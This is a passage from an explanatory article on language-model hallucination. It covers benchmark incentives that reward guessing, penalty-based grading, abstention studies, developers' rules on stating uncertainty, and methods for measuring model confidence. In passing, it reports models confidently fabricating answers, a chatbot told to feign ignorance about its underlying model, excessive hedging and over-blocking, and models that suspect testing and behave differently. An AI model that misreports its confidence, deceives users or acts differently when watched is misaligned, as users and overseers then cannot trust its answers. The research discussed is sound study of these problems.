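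*Innovation* (2026) points out that in the 2023 framework, a statement is a fact only if the source of the training documents could produce it. A model trained on Wikipedia would then "hallucinate" whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The newer theorem instead divides texts into valid ones and errors, so a true statement can count as valid even if it is new.

Models also make errors about things that are not singletons. Books and articles are usually mentioned many times, yet invented references have been a common hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less well than a database does. Counting letters is hard for a similar reason, since models process text in chunks of several letters. *Why language models hallucinate*, a preprint, reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials when asked how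 many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, got it right.

This does not make errors inevitable in a finished assistant. The preprint describes a program that would never hallucinate because it answers only what it can with a database of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training could move a model in that direction, so the theory needs a separate explanation of why assistants still guess.

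### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero. Even a blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Abstaining therefore never scores higher on average than guessing, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

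Model B, from the first section, shows what this does to a careful model. Suppose it abstains on the 50 answers it marked "30%":

| | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| B abstains below 50% | 45 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

On a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy, the careful version drops from 60% to 45%.

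To see how common such grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four influential leaderboards in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They included the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's code fixes a software problem, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even on that scale, an unhelpful reply might get 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing hallucinations might get 5 or 6.

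The survey was small, and abstention makes more sense on some of these tests than on others. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas, which leaves little to be unsure about. Humanity's Last Exam mainly scores accuracy but also reports how well models' confidence matches it. Kalai and colleagues do not consider calibration error a substitute for penalising mistakes, because a model that was always wrong and always stated 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

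A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how accuracy can hide a large difference in errors. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues ran it first in the usual way and then with an instruction to guess when unsure:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, usual test | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, usual test | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
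| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the usual test, the older model, o4-mini, is more accurate than the newer one, although it makes almost four times as many errors. OpenAI's web article reports the same pattern with somewhat different figures. There, o4-mini got 24% of answers right and 75% wrong, while the newer model got 22% right and 26% wrong.

When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini becomes the more accurate one. Its accuracy rises by 5.8 percentage points, but its error rate rises by 55.9, nearly ten times as much. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the answers it had withheld would have been right, compared with 43% of those it had originally given, so its abstentions were far from random.

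It is harder to say how much of today's guessing comes from leaderboards. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers end up selecting for guessing because they use test scores to choose data, designs and finished models. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. OpenAI's release of GPT-5-mini shows that a developer can accept a lower accuracy score in exchange for fewer errors.

### Stating the penalty in the question

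An old remedy is to take points off for wrong answers, as some exams do, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. If an error costs *L* points, a guess earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). Call that threshold *t*. To make a model answer only when it is more than *t* likely to be right, the penalty must be

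L = t ÷ (1 − t)

For a guess that is 60% likely to be right, the results are:

| Threshold *t* | Penalty *L* | Expected score of the guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.60 − 1.20 = −0.60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.60 − 3.60 = −3.00 |

(The preprint mistakenly gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2.) Rewarding abstention can create the same incentive. If abstaining earns 0.75 points and an error earns nothing, the 60% guess is again the worse choice. This applies Chow's reject rule from the 1950s to exam questions.

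Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. No single penalty suits every question, because a wrong expansion of "PGGB" does little harm but a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry could be dangerous. If the penalty is hidden, the model's level of caution can only be a guess, and developers can reasonably argue that the chosen penalty is unfair. A stated penalty sets a confidence threshold, and the best policy is always to answer when the chance of being right exceeds that threshold. The preprint calls this behavioural calibration. Testers can check it by varying the threshold and counting right and wrong answers, without asking the model for a percentage.

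They also want open rubrics in the main tests. Specialised hallucination tests already exist, but a model that does well on one may score lower on dozens of other tests that reward guessing.

Their experiment asked whether grading affects the case for adopting a simple safeguard. The safeguard has a model answer each question twice, then asks the same model whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. In February 2026 they tried this on four leading models of the time with all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each cell below gives the score without the check and then with it:

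| | Usual test, accuracy | Usual test, errors cost 1 | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

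The check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it also reduced the share of wrong answers, which is the difference between the first two columns, from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. With an open rubric, the check improved every score.

The second column complicates the case for open rubrics. The check helped every model there even though none knew about the penalty, so penalizing errors is enough to reverse the incentive. Telling the models about the penalty also helped, even without the check. It raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, which suggests that these models became more selective when they knew errors would lower their scores. The gains in the third column come from a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers, because abstaining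 is pointless when errors carry no penalty.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by answering nothing. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, even though it had been instructed to abstain when less than 75% confident. In all but one of the cases tested, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but still not often enough.

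### What an open rubric leaves out

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it must be, and that ordinary tests are more realistic in that respect. A test could instead use a hidden penalty suited to each question, which would show whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be. They think this would be worthwhile but difficult, because people would have to agree on how harmful each mistake would be. In the meantime, a model could do well on tests that state their penalties by becoming cautious only when it sees exam instructions.

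Right, wrong and abstain are also too few categories. A grader limited to these three must either ignore the hedge in a hedged answer or count the answer as an abstention. Kalai and colleagues call their scheme deliberately simple and would like tests to credit hedged answers too. They argue that a false choice between three options is better than one between two. That is fair, but a developer who followed the scheme closely would have no reason to teach a model to hedge. Scoring rules such as the Brier score do reward graded confidence, and some developers now train models on them.

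A more basic objection is that grading cannot teach a model to recognise what it doesn't know. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a rebuttal of the OpenAI argument, holds that hallucination follows from the architecture of language models. On this view, a model has no access to the world, so it cannot detect that a claim lacks grounding, and rewards can change only its surface behaviour. But GPT-5-mini's withheld answers were much less likely to be right than the ones it gave, so something in the model did distinguish them. That signal may be crude, perhaps reflecting only how obscure a question is, but it could still help a person decide which answers to check.

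A model also needs to apply the stated threshold to whatever confidence signal it has. Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that the confidence of Google's Gemma 3 27B tracked its error rate closely and predicted when it would abstain. But when the instructions set a threshold, the model gave its own confidence too little weight. A one-point rise in percentage confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

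Smaller models do much worse. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested open rubrics on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but it lowered the rate by 5.5 percentage points without the line and by less than one point with it. All 12 versions scored below zero at the 75% threshold.

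Moon then tested the models without requiring them to estimate their own accuracy. Each model saw one of its own answers, the probability that it was correct, and the scoring rule, and had to either give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04. At least some of them seem to have trouble applying the rule itself, though Moon cautions that others were still factoring in their own estimate of whether the answer was correct. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored higher on this test, at 0.46 and 0.31, but the threshold still barely affected their decisions on ordinary questions.

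These results limit what testers can conclude from a high abstention rate. A model may abstain because the prompt offers the phrase "I abstain", and it may abstain on the wrong questions. A model that never answers scores zero whatever the penalty for wrong answers, so testers also need to report how many questions a model answered and what share of those it got right.

One way around the problem is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, converted the reply into a probability using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if the probability was high enough. At a threshold of 50%, this clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction. But it depended on having suitable questions for the conversion. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and used it on another set about less popular subjects, it did worse at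 the 75% threshold than always abstaining.

Training can also make a model respond to a stated threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) first explains why an earlier attempt failed. In a common training method, a model answers the same question several times, and the program subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the spread of the rewards. Suppose two of four answers are right and two are wrong. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, they are 1, 1, −9 and −9. This adjustment turns both sets into 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the model learns the same thing whatever the penalty.

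He and colleagues dropped the division and scaled down the largest penalties as training went on, so that they would not outweigh the rest. They tested the resulting 4-billion-parameter model on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Small models can therefore learn to take a stated target into account, but at the 90% target this one still fell about nine points short on average.

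## What developers now ask of their models

OpenAI had a rule about uncertainty before it published its explanation of why models guess. It describes the behaviour it wants in a public document called the Model Spec. When the first version appeared in May 2024, *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Express uncertainty" among the defaults. Later versions of the Spec give much more detail on when and how a model should hedge.

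### OpenAI's ranking of answers

In the version dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) ranks five outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

Grading by accuracy gives confident and hedged right answers the same score, and it scores a missing answer the same as a wrong one, hedged or confident. OpenAI's ranking separates all five outcomes. The grading of Kalai and colleagues, which uses only right, wrong or abstain, does not separate hedged answers from confident ones.

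An order alone cannot tell a model when to hedge. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −0.5 and −1.5 points, and the model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right. The expected scores are:

- **Plain answer:** *p* − 1.5(1 − *p*)
- **Hedged answer:** 0.8*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*)
- **No answer:** 0

The model should then abstain when *p* is below about 38%, hedge between 38% and 83%, and answer plainly above that. For a drug dose, a wrong answer might score −4 with a hedge and −9 without one, which raises the two thresholds to 83% and 96%. Both sets of scores are consistent with the ranking, but a model that is 70% sure should hedge under the first set and abstain under the second.

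OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a model should say it is uncertain whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The warning should be more explicit when the model is less certain or when a wrong answer could do more harm. That harm can range from embarrassment to serious physical injury.

OpenAI illustrates this in the Spec with MD5 hashes, 32-character codes that a program computes from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears widely online, so a model may give it from memory, and adding "If I remember correctly" is a minor fault. The hash of "gremlin" is not widely published, so the model should admit that it is unsure and recommend a tool. A guess has practically no chance of being right, since there are 2¹²⁸ possible hashes. It breaks the rule even if the model adds "I believe", though a guess without the hedge is worse.

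OpenAI is more lenient about hard competition math problems. It counts a flawed solution as a minor fault if the model names the assumption it doubts, and it treats an admission of failure after several attempts the same way. But it counts both a confident wrong solution and an immediate reply that the problem is too hard as violations, so a model can't avoid violations by abstaining from everything difficult.

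OpenAI wants its models to express uncertainty in ordinary phrases. A model should say "I don't know" when it has no leading guess, "I think" when it has one that may well be wrong, and "If my sources are correct" when the cause of the doubt matters. It should not give percentages unless someone asks. For the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age, it can answer "over 100" or "100-150", but not "127".

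The preference for words over numbers makes answers easier to read but their calibration harder to check, because the Spec does not assign a numerical probability to "I think".

### Feigned and prescribed doubt

The rule on expressing uncertainty is a "guideline", the weakest kind of rule in OpenAI's Model Spec. The commentator thezvi explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that context can implicitly override a guideline, but only an explicit instruction can override a "user-level" principle. OpenAI's ban on lying is user-level. It also bans withholding information that would materially change someone's understanding, and requires models to be forthright about their confidence.

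A company that builds a product on an OpenAI model can tell the model to feign ignorance. In one of OpenAI's examples from 2025, a company wants to hide that its chatbot, Fred, is built on GPT-4. When a user asks whether Fred runs on GPT-4, the approved reply begins "I'm not sure". OpenAI adds that misleading people this way may violate its usage policies. In another example, someone tries to confirm a recipe for a chemical weapon by asking whether any application combines certain chemicals. The model should reply that it knows of none, because a refusal would itself reveal information.

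OpenAI expects questions like the one about chemicals to be extremely rare in normal use, and the false reply to them has an obvious justification. The Fred case is harder to defend from a user's point of view. Users deciding how far to trust a chatbot may want to look up the underlying model's test results, and a false "I'm not sure" prevents this.

OpenAI also prescribes doubt on one subject, whether the model is conscious. The model should treat the question as open, and OpenAI's sample answer includes the words "I'm quite uncertain". OpenAI calls this a practical choice and believes it reflects the scientific consensus. The answer may be sensible, but it is not faithful uncertainty as Yona and colleagues defined it, because it comes from a rule and would be the same whatever the model's internal confidence.

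### The October 2026 revision

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised its Model Spec around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and transparent, support human agency, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model is unsure of. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves".

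An earlier update, dated 18 August 2026 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle questions that rest on false or unsupported premises.

The October revision seems to have changed the framing more than the substance. thezvi compared the two texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) summarises OpenAI's list of changes, which does not include the ranking of answers.

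The new text does say more about who decides. A model may tell people about consequences they have overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually choose as their actual choice. In Infobae's example, a user is comparing job offers. The model can consider the user's earlier request for predictable hours, as long as it states the assumption and lets the user correct it. This is close to epistemic control, because the user can see and reject one of the reasons for the advice.

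These are aims, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the guidelines.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic published a new version of Claude's constitution, its counterpart to the Spec, in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and to be transparent about its confidence and reasoning. According to thezvi, OpenAI writes rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. An outsider can use OpenAI's examples to judge whether a given reply complies. Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgment, which may cope better with unforeseen cases but is harder to audit.

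Google's model cards describe how a model was built, how it scored and where it falls short. The card for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) lists hallucination as a general limitation of such models, but this warning does not specify when the model should admit doubt.

### The reasons developers give

The developers' reasons differ a good deal in how much support they come with:

| Reason for admitting uncertainty | Who gives it | Support |
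|---|---|---|
| It earns trust | OpenAI, Anthropic | Mostly asserted; Anthropic adds that trust matters more as AI gains influence |
| Wrong answers can do harm | OpenAI | Argued: the warning should grow with the doubt and the possible damage |
| People should decide for themselves | OpenAI, Anthropic | Asserted as a value |
| Agents may act on a wrong assumption | OpenAI | Argued from costs |
| Accuracy tests reward guessing | OpenAI's researchers | Argued, with proofs and an experiment |

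OpenAI asks agents, models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, to weigh the user's time against the harm a mistake could do. Asking a trivial question wastes time, so the model should state an assumption and carry on. But it should ask before doing something that may be irreversible, such as making a payment or sending a message that could go to an ex instead of a spouse.

The argument from harm matters most in fields such as medicine, where a wrong dose can injure someone. But it holds only if people notice a stated doubt and act on it. A hedge also can't build trust or support agency if nobody reads it, and experiments with users are needed to find out whether people do.

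### Hedging to avoid an answer

Hedging can also let a model avoid commitment or blame. OpenAI's 2025 rules list "excessive hedging" as a fault, with the example "there's no one-size-fits-all solution". They also discourage needless disclaimers, repeated apologies and reminders that the speaker is an AI. OpenAI says such remarks waste time and that users may find them condescending.

Several of the Spec's examples show the difference between doubt and evasion. When a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model may not call this a complex question with many perspectives, because no serious opposing view exists. When a user asks why one company wants to buy another, the model may pass on what reports suggest and add that neither company has confirmed it. It may not reply that the reason is hard to say and all just speculation. That reply admits the same uncertainty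 but gives the user nothing to look into.

When a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle, the approved reply explains that the label is illegible and asks for the name of the drug. Replying "I can't answer that" is a violation, and so is guessing that the pills look like ibuprofen.

Anthropic's constitution treats needless caveats as over-caution. A caveat that protects the developer, for example, may be true but useless. The constitution also says Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", which addresses the slightly different fault of giving a deliberately vague answer that hides a view the model could have given.

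OpenAI's ranking would discourage blanket hedging if developers used it for scoring. Take Model B from the first section, with 50 answers at 90% confidence and 50 at 30%, and the first set of points above:

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answer everything plainly | 0.00 |
| Hedge every answer | 0.28 |
| Answer plainly at 90%, abstain at 30% | 0.375 |

Hedging every answer is better than claiming certainty about every answer, but worse than expressing doubt selectively. A test scored only on whether answers are right cannot distinguish a model that always hedges from one that always claims certainty.

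The sentence on excessive hedging belonged to the Spec's guidance on style, most of which OpenAI retired in October 2026. According to Infobae, OpenAI reasoned that the form of a reply should adapt to each user's preferences, language and culture. OpenAI kept some firmer standards, including the one on answering objectively. There is a good case for letting users choose between brief and detailed answers. Hedging is different, because whether a hedge reflects real doubt affects what the answer means.

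### How developers came to report errors

Developers asked their models for candour, but their launch announcements mostly reported accuracy. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it highlighted a score of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, as a sign of progress in factual accuracy. The score was far ahead of its rivals' scores. But it doesn't show whether the model admitted ignorance or made something up on the other 27.9% of questions, which a user would want to know.

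Some developers had separated wrong answers from admissions of uncertainty before then. When Anthropic announced Claude 3 in March 2024, it sorted answers to hard factual questions into correct answers, incorrect answers and admissions of uncertainty. OpenAI's system card for o3, the technical report released with the model in April 2025, gave both accuracy and a hallucination rate on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. Accuracy alone would have shown only an improvement, from 47% for the earlier o1 to 59% for o3, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 16% to 33%.

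Anthropic's system cards later combined the two kinds of result in a net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, with abstentions counted as zero. Kalai and colleagues tried the same grading, with a penalty of 1 per error. On the SimpleQA results in the previous section, GPT-5-mini would have a net score of 16.0 − 20.8 = −4.8, far above o4-mini's 20.6 − 76.8 = −56.2, although it gave fewer right answers.

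Anthropic's system cards present honesty as a matter of safety, separate from how capable the model is. The abstract of the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, begins with software engineering, agentic tasks and knowledge work, and mentions honesty later, among the safety evaluations. The summary of the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, also begins with gains in coding, computer use and long-running work. But a model is more useful to people who rely on its answers if they can tell which ones to doubt.

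### Why an accurate model can have a high "hallucination rate"

The firm Artificial Analysis brought a penalty for errors into its public comparisons with AA-Omniscience, which it introduced in November 2025. The test has 6,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. A model may decline to answer, and Artificial Analysis publishes three main results:

- **Accuracy** = right answers ÷ all questions
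- **Omniscience Index** = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions
- **Hallucination rate** = wrong answers ÷ all questions the model did not get right

The index is a net score on a scale from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is less intuitive, because it leaves out every question the model got right. It measures how often the model gave a wrong answer when it had no right one to give. Three invented models show how far the measures can diverge:

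| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Index | Hallucination rate | Total if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 54 | 41 | 5 | 13 | 89% | −69 |
| Cautious | 30 | 20 | 50 | 10 | 29% | −30 |
| Near-perfect | 98 | 2 | 0 | 96 | 100% | 92 |

The near-perfect model has the worst possible hallucination rate because it answered both of the questions it should have declined. Its users would still meet only two false answers in 100, compared with 20 from the cautious model. (Artificial Analysis has a further category for partly correct answers, which the table omits.)

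The bold model resembles Gemini 3 Pro, which took first place on the index at its launch with a score of 13. It got about 54% of the questions right, the highest accuracy of any model at the time. Google was promoting it for its factual accuracy, but on the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer about 88% of the time instead of admitting that it didn't know. This second figure is its hallucination rate. Accuracy measures how much a model knows, while the hallucination rate helps users judge whether it will decline to answer when it doesn't know.

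The index is also limited because it fixes the penalty at one point per error. That puts the bold model ahead of the cautious one, but a penalty of three points would reverse the order. A student looking for quiz answers and a pharmacist could reasonably choose different models from the same results, and they would need all three counts to do so.

Hallucination rates from different publishers are also easy to confuse. In its system cards, OpenAI divides errors by all questions, while Artificial Analysis divides them by the questions the model did not get right. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini got 20.8% of all questions wrong, but its rate by the second method would be 20.8 ÷ 84.0, or about 25%. For o4-mini, the two rates would be 76.8% and about 97%.

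### What launches put first in autumn 2026

The launch pages of autumn 2026 show a modest change at OpenAI and little at Anthropic. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, from September, gives "Factuality" its own heading, after professional work and before coding and computer use. It also lists factuality among the strengths of GPT-6 Astra, the larger model released earlier that month. But it promotes Sol and Luna mainly for offering intelligence at lower cost. A model can also become more factual by knowing more, without getting better at admitting what it doesn't know.

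Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, opens with improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. It then lists achievements, including solutions to two problems in black hole physics and a 30-hour formalisation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It goes on to cover speed and price, then safety and alignment, but no heading concerns factual errors or uncertainty. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* promotes the model for its performance and for running costs 40% lower than Opus 5's.

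Candour had featured more prominently earlier in the year. The Decoder's *Anthropic ships Claude Opus 4.8 as a "modest but tangible improvement"* describes a model designed to be more upfront about its mistakes. Even so, the benchmark results came first, including 49.8% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, one of the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised for giving no credit for "I don't know".

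The November news did cover one kind of non-answer, the blocked request. In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. These blocks came from its cybersecurity and biology safeguards and had nothing to do with uncertainty. A developer has a clear commercial reason to advertise fewer blocks because customers notice them, and an honest "I don't know" can look to a customer like the same failure to help.

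Developers have made stating uncertainty an official aim for their models and cover it in their technical reports, but the order of their launch pages shows that they still expect capability results to sell the models. That order is weak evidence of what a company works on, because launch pages are written for buyers.

Better reporting may also fail to show how models behave in ordinary use. Help Net Security reports that, compared with other recent Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced a suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. A model that recognises a factual test may abstain more carefully than it does with ordinary users.

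## How well models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones

The first premise holds only if a model's internal confidence tends to be lower when its answer is wrong. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found early evidence of this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They had large models answer questions, then showed each model its own answer and asked whether it was true. The probability the model assigned to "True", known as P(True), partly predicted whether the answer was right. They also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, but this ability carried over only partly to new kinds of question.

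Later work found that post-training damages calibration. Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence, including OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, that raw models are well calibrated and that the assistants built from them are much more overconfident. Standard post-training tends to concentrate probability on the answer that was already most likely. Suppose a raw model assigns 60% to 1961 as a birth year and 40% to 1963, and is right on 60% of such questions. If post-training raises the 60% to 95%, the model will output 1961 almost every time, even though the training added no information about the date.

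An overconfident model can still discriminate between its right and wrong answers. If it states 95% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time, and 99% in answers that are right 90% of the time, its figures are too high but in the right order. Wang and Zhang tested Qwen3-4B, a small open assistant, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. It got 26% right, and its stated confidence was off by an average of 64 percentage points, so it must have claimed about 90% on a typical answer. Yet its AUROC on the same questions was 0.73, well above the 0.5 expected by chance.

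### Three ways to read internal confidence

The most direct method of measuring a model's confidence is to multiply together the probabilities of the words in its answer. The result measures how likely that exact wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one date but splits it evenly among three ways of writing that date, each version gets only about a third, so a confident answer gets a low score. P(True) avoids this problem because the reply is a single word. Outsiders can't use either method when a company hides the probabilities.

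The second method is to ask again and measure agreement. Semantic entropy is a widely used version. A second program sorts the repeated answers into groups with the same meaning, and the score depends on how the answers spread across the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group

Suppose five attempts produce "1961", "In 1961", "He was born in 1961", "The year was 1961" and "1963". These five wordings have only two meanings, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.50. It would be 0 if all five answers agreed and 1.61 if they gave five different years. Wang and Zhang found that methods that check whether answers contradict each other generally beat methods that compare how similar their meanings are overall. They suggest that two answers can be very similar and still disagree on a name or a date.

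Agreement between a model's repeated answers misses any error that the model makes consistently. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and a DeepSeek model called Flash 100 trivia questions, then dropped one whose answer was disputed. Each model gave an answer with a confidence figure, rated the same answer again in a separate request, and answered the question three more times.

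| AUROC on 99 trivia questions | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.937 | 0.956 |
| Confidence stated on a second look | 0.959 | 0.920 |
| Agreement with three further answers | 0.790 | 0.765 |

Sonnet made eight errors and repeated two of them in all three further answers, while DeepSeek made nine and repeated four. The repeated errors included a wrong origin for the ambulance. The comparison puts agreement between answers at a slight disadvantage as a measure, because three further answers allow only four possible scores, which produces many ties. The program also compared the wording of short answers instead of grouping them by meaning.

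Wang and Zhang ran larger tests, which suggest that the best method depends on the model. They asked the models 500 trivia questions and calculated semantic entropy from five repeated answers to each question. To measure stated confidence, they had the models list several candidate answers and divide 100% among them.

| AUROC on trivia | Stated confidence | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.75 | 0.81 |
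| Qwen3-30B | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 | 0.71 |

Agreement was a better guide than stated confidence for the two less accurate models, but a worse one for the two more accurate models. This may be because stronger models make fewer scattered guesses, so a larger share of their errors are firm misconceptions. The pattern did not hold for DeepSeek-V3.2 on HotpotQA, where semantic entropy did slightly better.

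These results complicate the idea of faithful uncertainty, which requires a model's stated confidence to match how often its repeated answers agree. On the trivia questions, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence was a better guide to its errors than this agreement was, so matching the two perfectly would have made its confidence less useful to users for spotting errors.

The third method is to train a probe, a small program that predicts from a model's activations whether its answer is right. A probe can use information that doesn't appear in the output, but it requires access to the model and questions with known answers. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which probes generalised poorly beyond the questions used to train them. These probes may have learned something specific to those questions, such as which topics the model often gets wrong, rather than a general sign that an answer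 is right.

### Familiar names and introspection

Part of the signal seems to be familiarity. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how groups of features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku switch one another on and off, and found a pathway leading to "I can't answer" that is active by default. A familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan's, activates features that switch the pathway off, and the model answers. With an unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, the pathway stays on and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model made up the claim that Batkin played chess.

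This mechanism would catch many bad guesses, but a model can recognize a name without knowing the fact the user wants. For example, a famous scientist's name could switch off the default even if the model has never seen the scientist's birthday. The study followed individual prompts through one small model from 2024, so newer models may have a finer signal.

Familiarity also makes it hard to tell whether a model that hedges well is detecting its own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues warn that it could instead learn a rule such as "hedge when the question contains a rare name". They list three kinds of test that try to separate the two:

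- **Concept injection.** Researchers add the activation pattern for a concept to a model and ask whether it notices anything unusual. In *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2025), Lindsey reported that Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, even with the best settings.
- **Comparison between models.** Researchers check whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model can. If the second does equally well, the first may be using nothing that an outsider couldn't learn.
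- **Strategic games.** A model scores more points if it judges correctly when to rely on its own answer. Ackerman used such games in *Evidence for limited metacognition in LLMs* (2026) and, as the title indicates, found some ability of this kind, with clear limits.

Models also comment on their own introspection, but the comments are too uniform to be much use as evidence. When Anthropic interviewed Claude Opus 5 about its circumstances, 96.9% of the responses included a caveat that its self-reports were unreliable.

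### How recent models score

Yona and colleagues reviewed published AUROC values for factual questions and found that they cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. Most of the models tested are now old. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, using open models from 2023 such as Llama 2. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies, which contain many rare facts.

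Newer results vary much more. For Wang and Zhang's four models, stated confidence averaged 0.70 to 0.77 when they asked once, depending on the prompt, and 0.79 to 0.83 when they combined five attempts. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) covers five OpenAI models on 108 multiple-choice medical questions. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) breaks down the results of 33 models by subject area on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The table compares some of these scores with the trivia results from Meyer and colleagues.

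| Model | Questions | AUROC | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Trivia | 0.956 | 9 of 99 |
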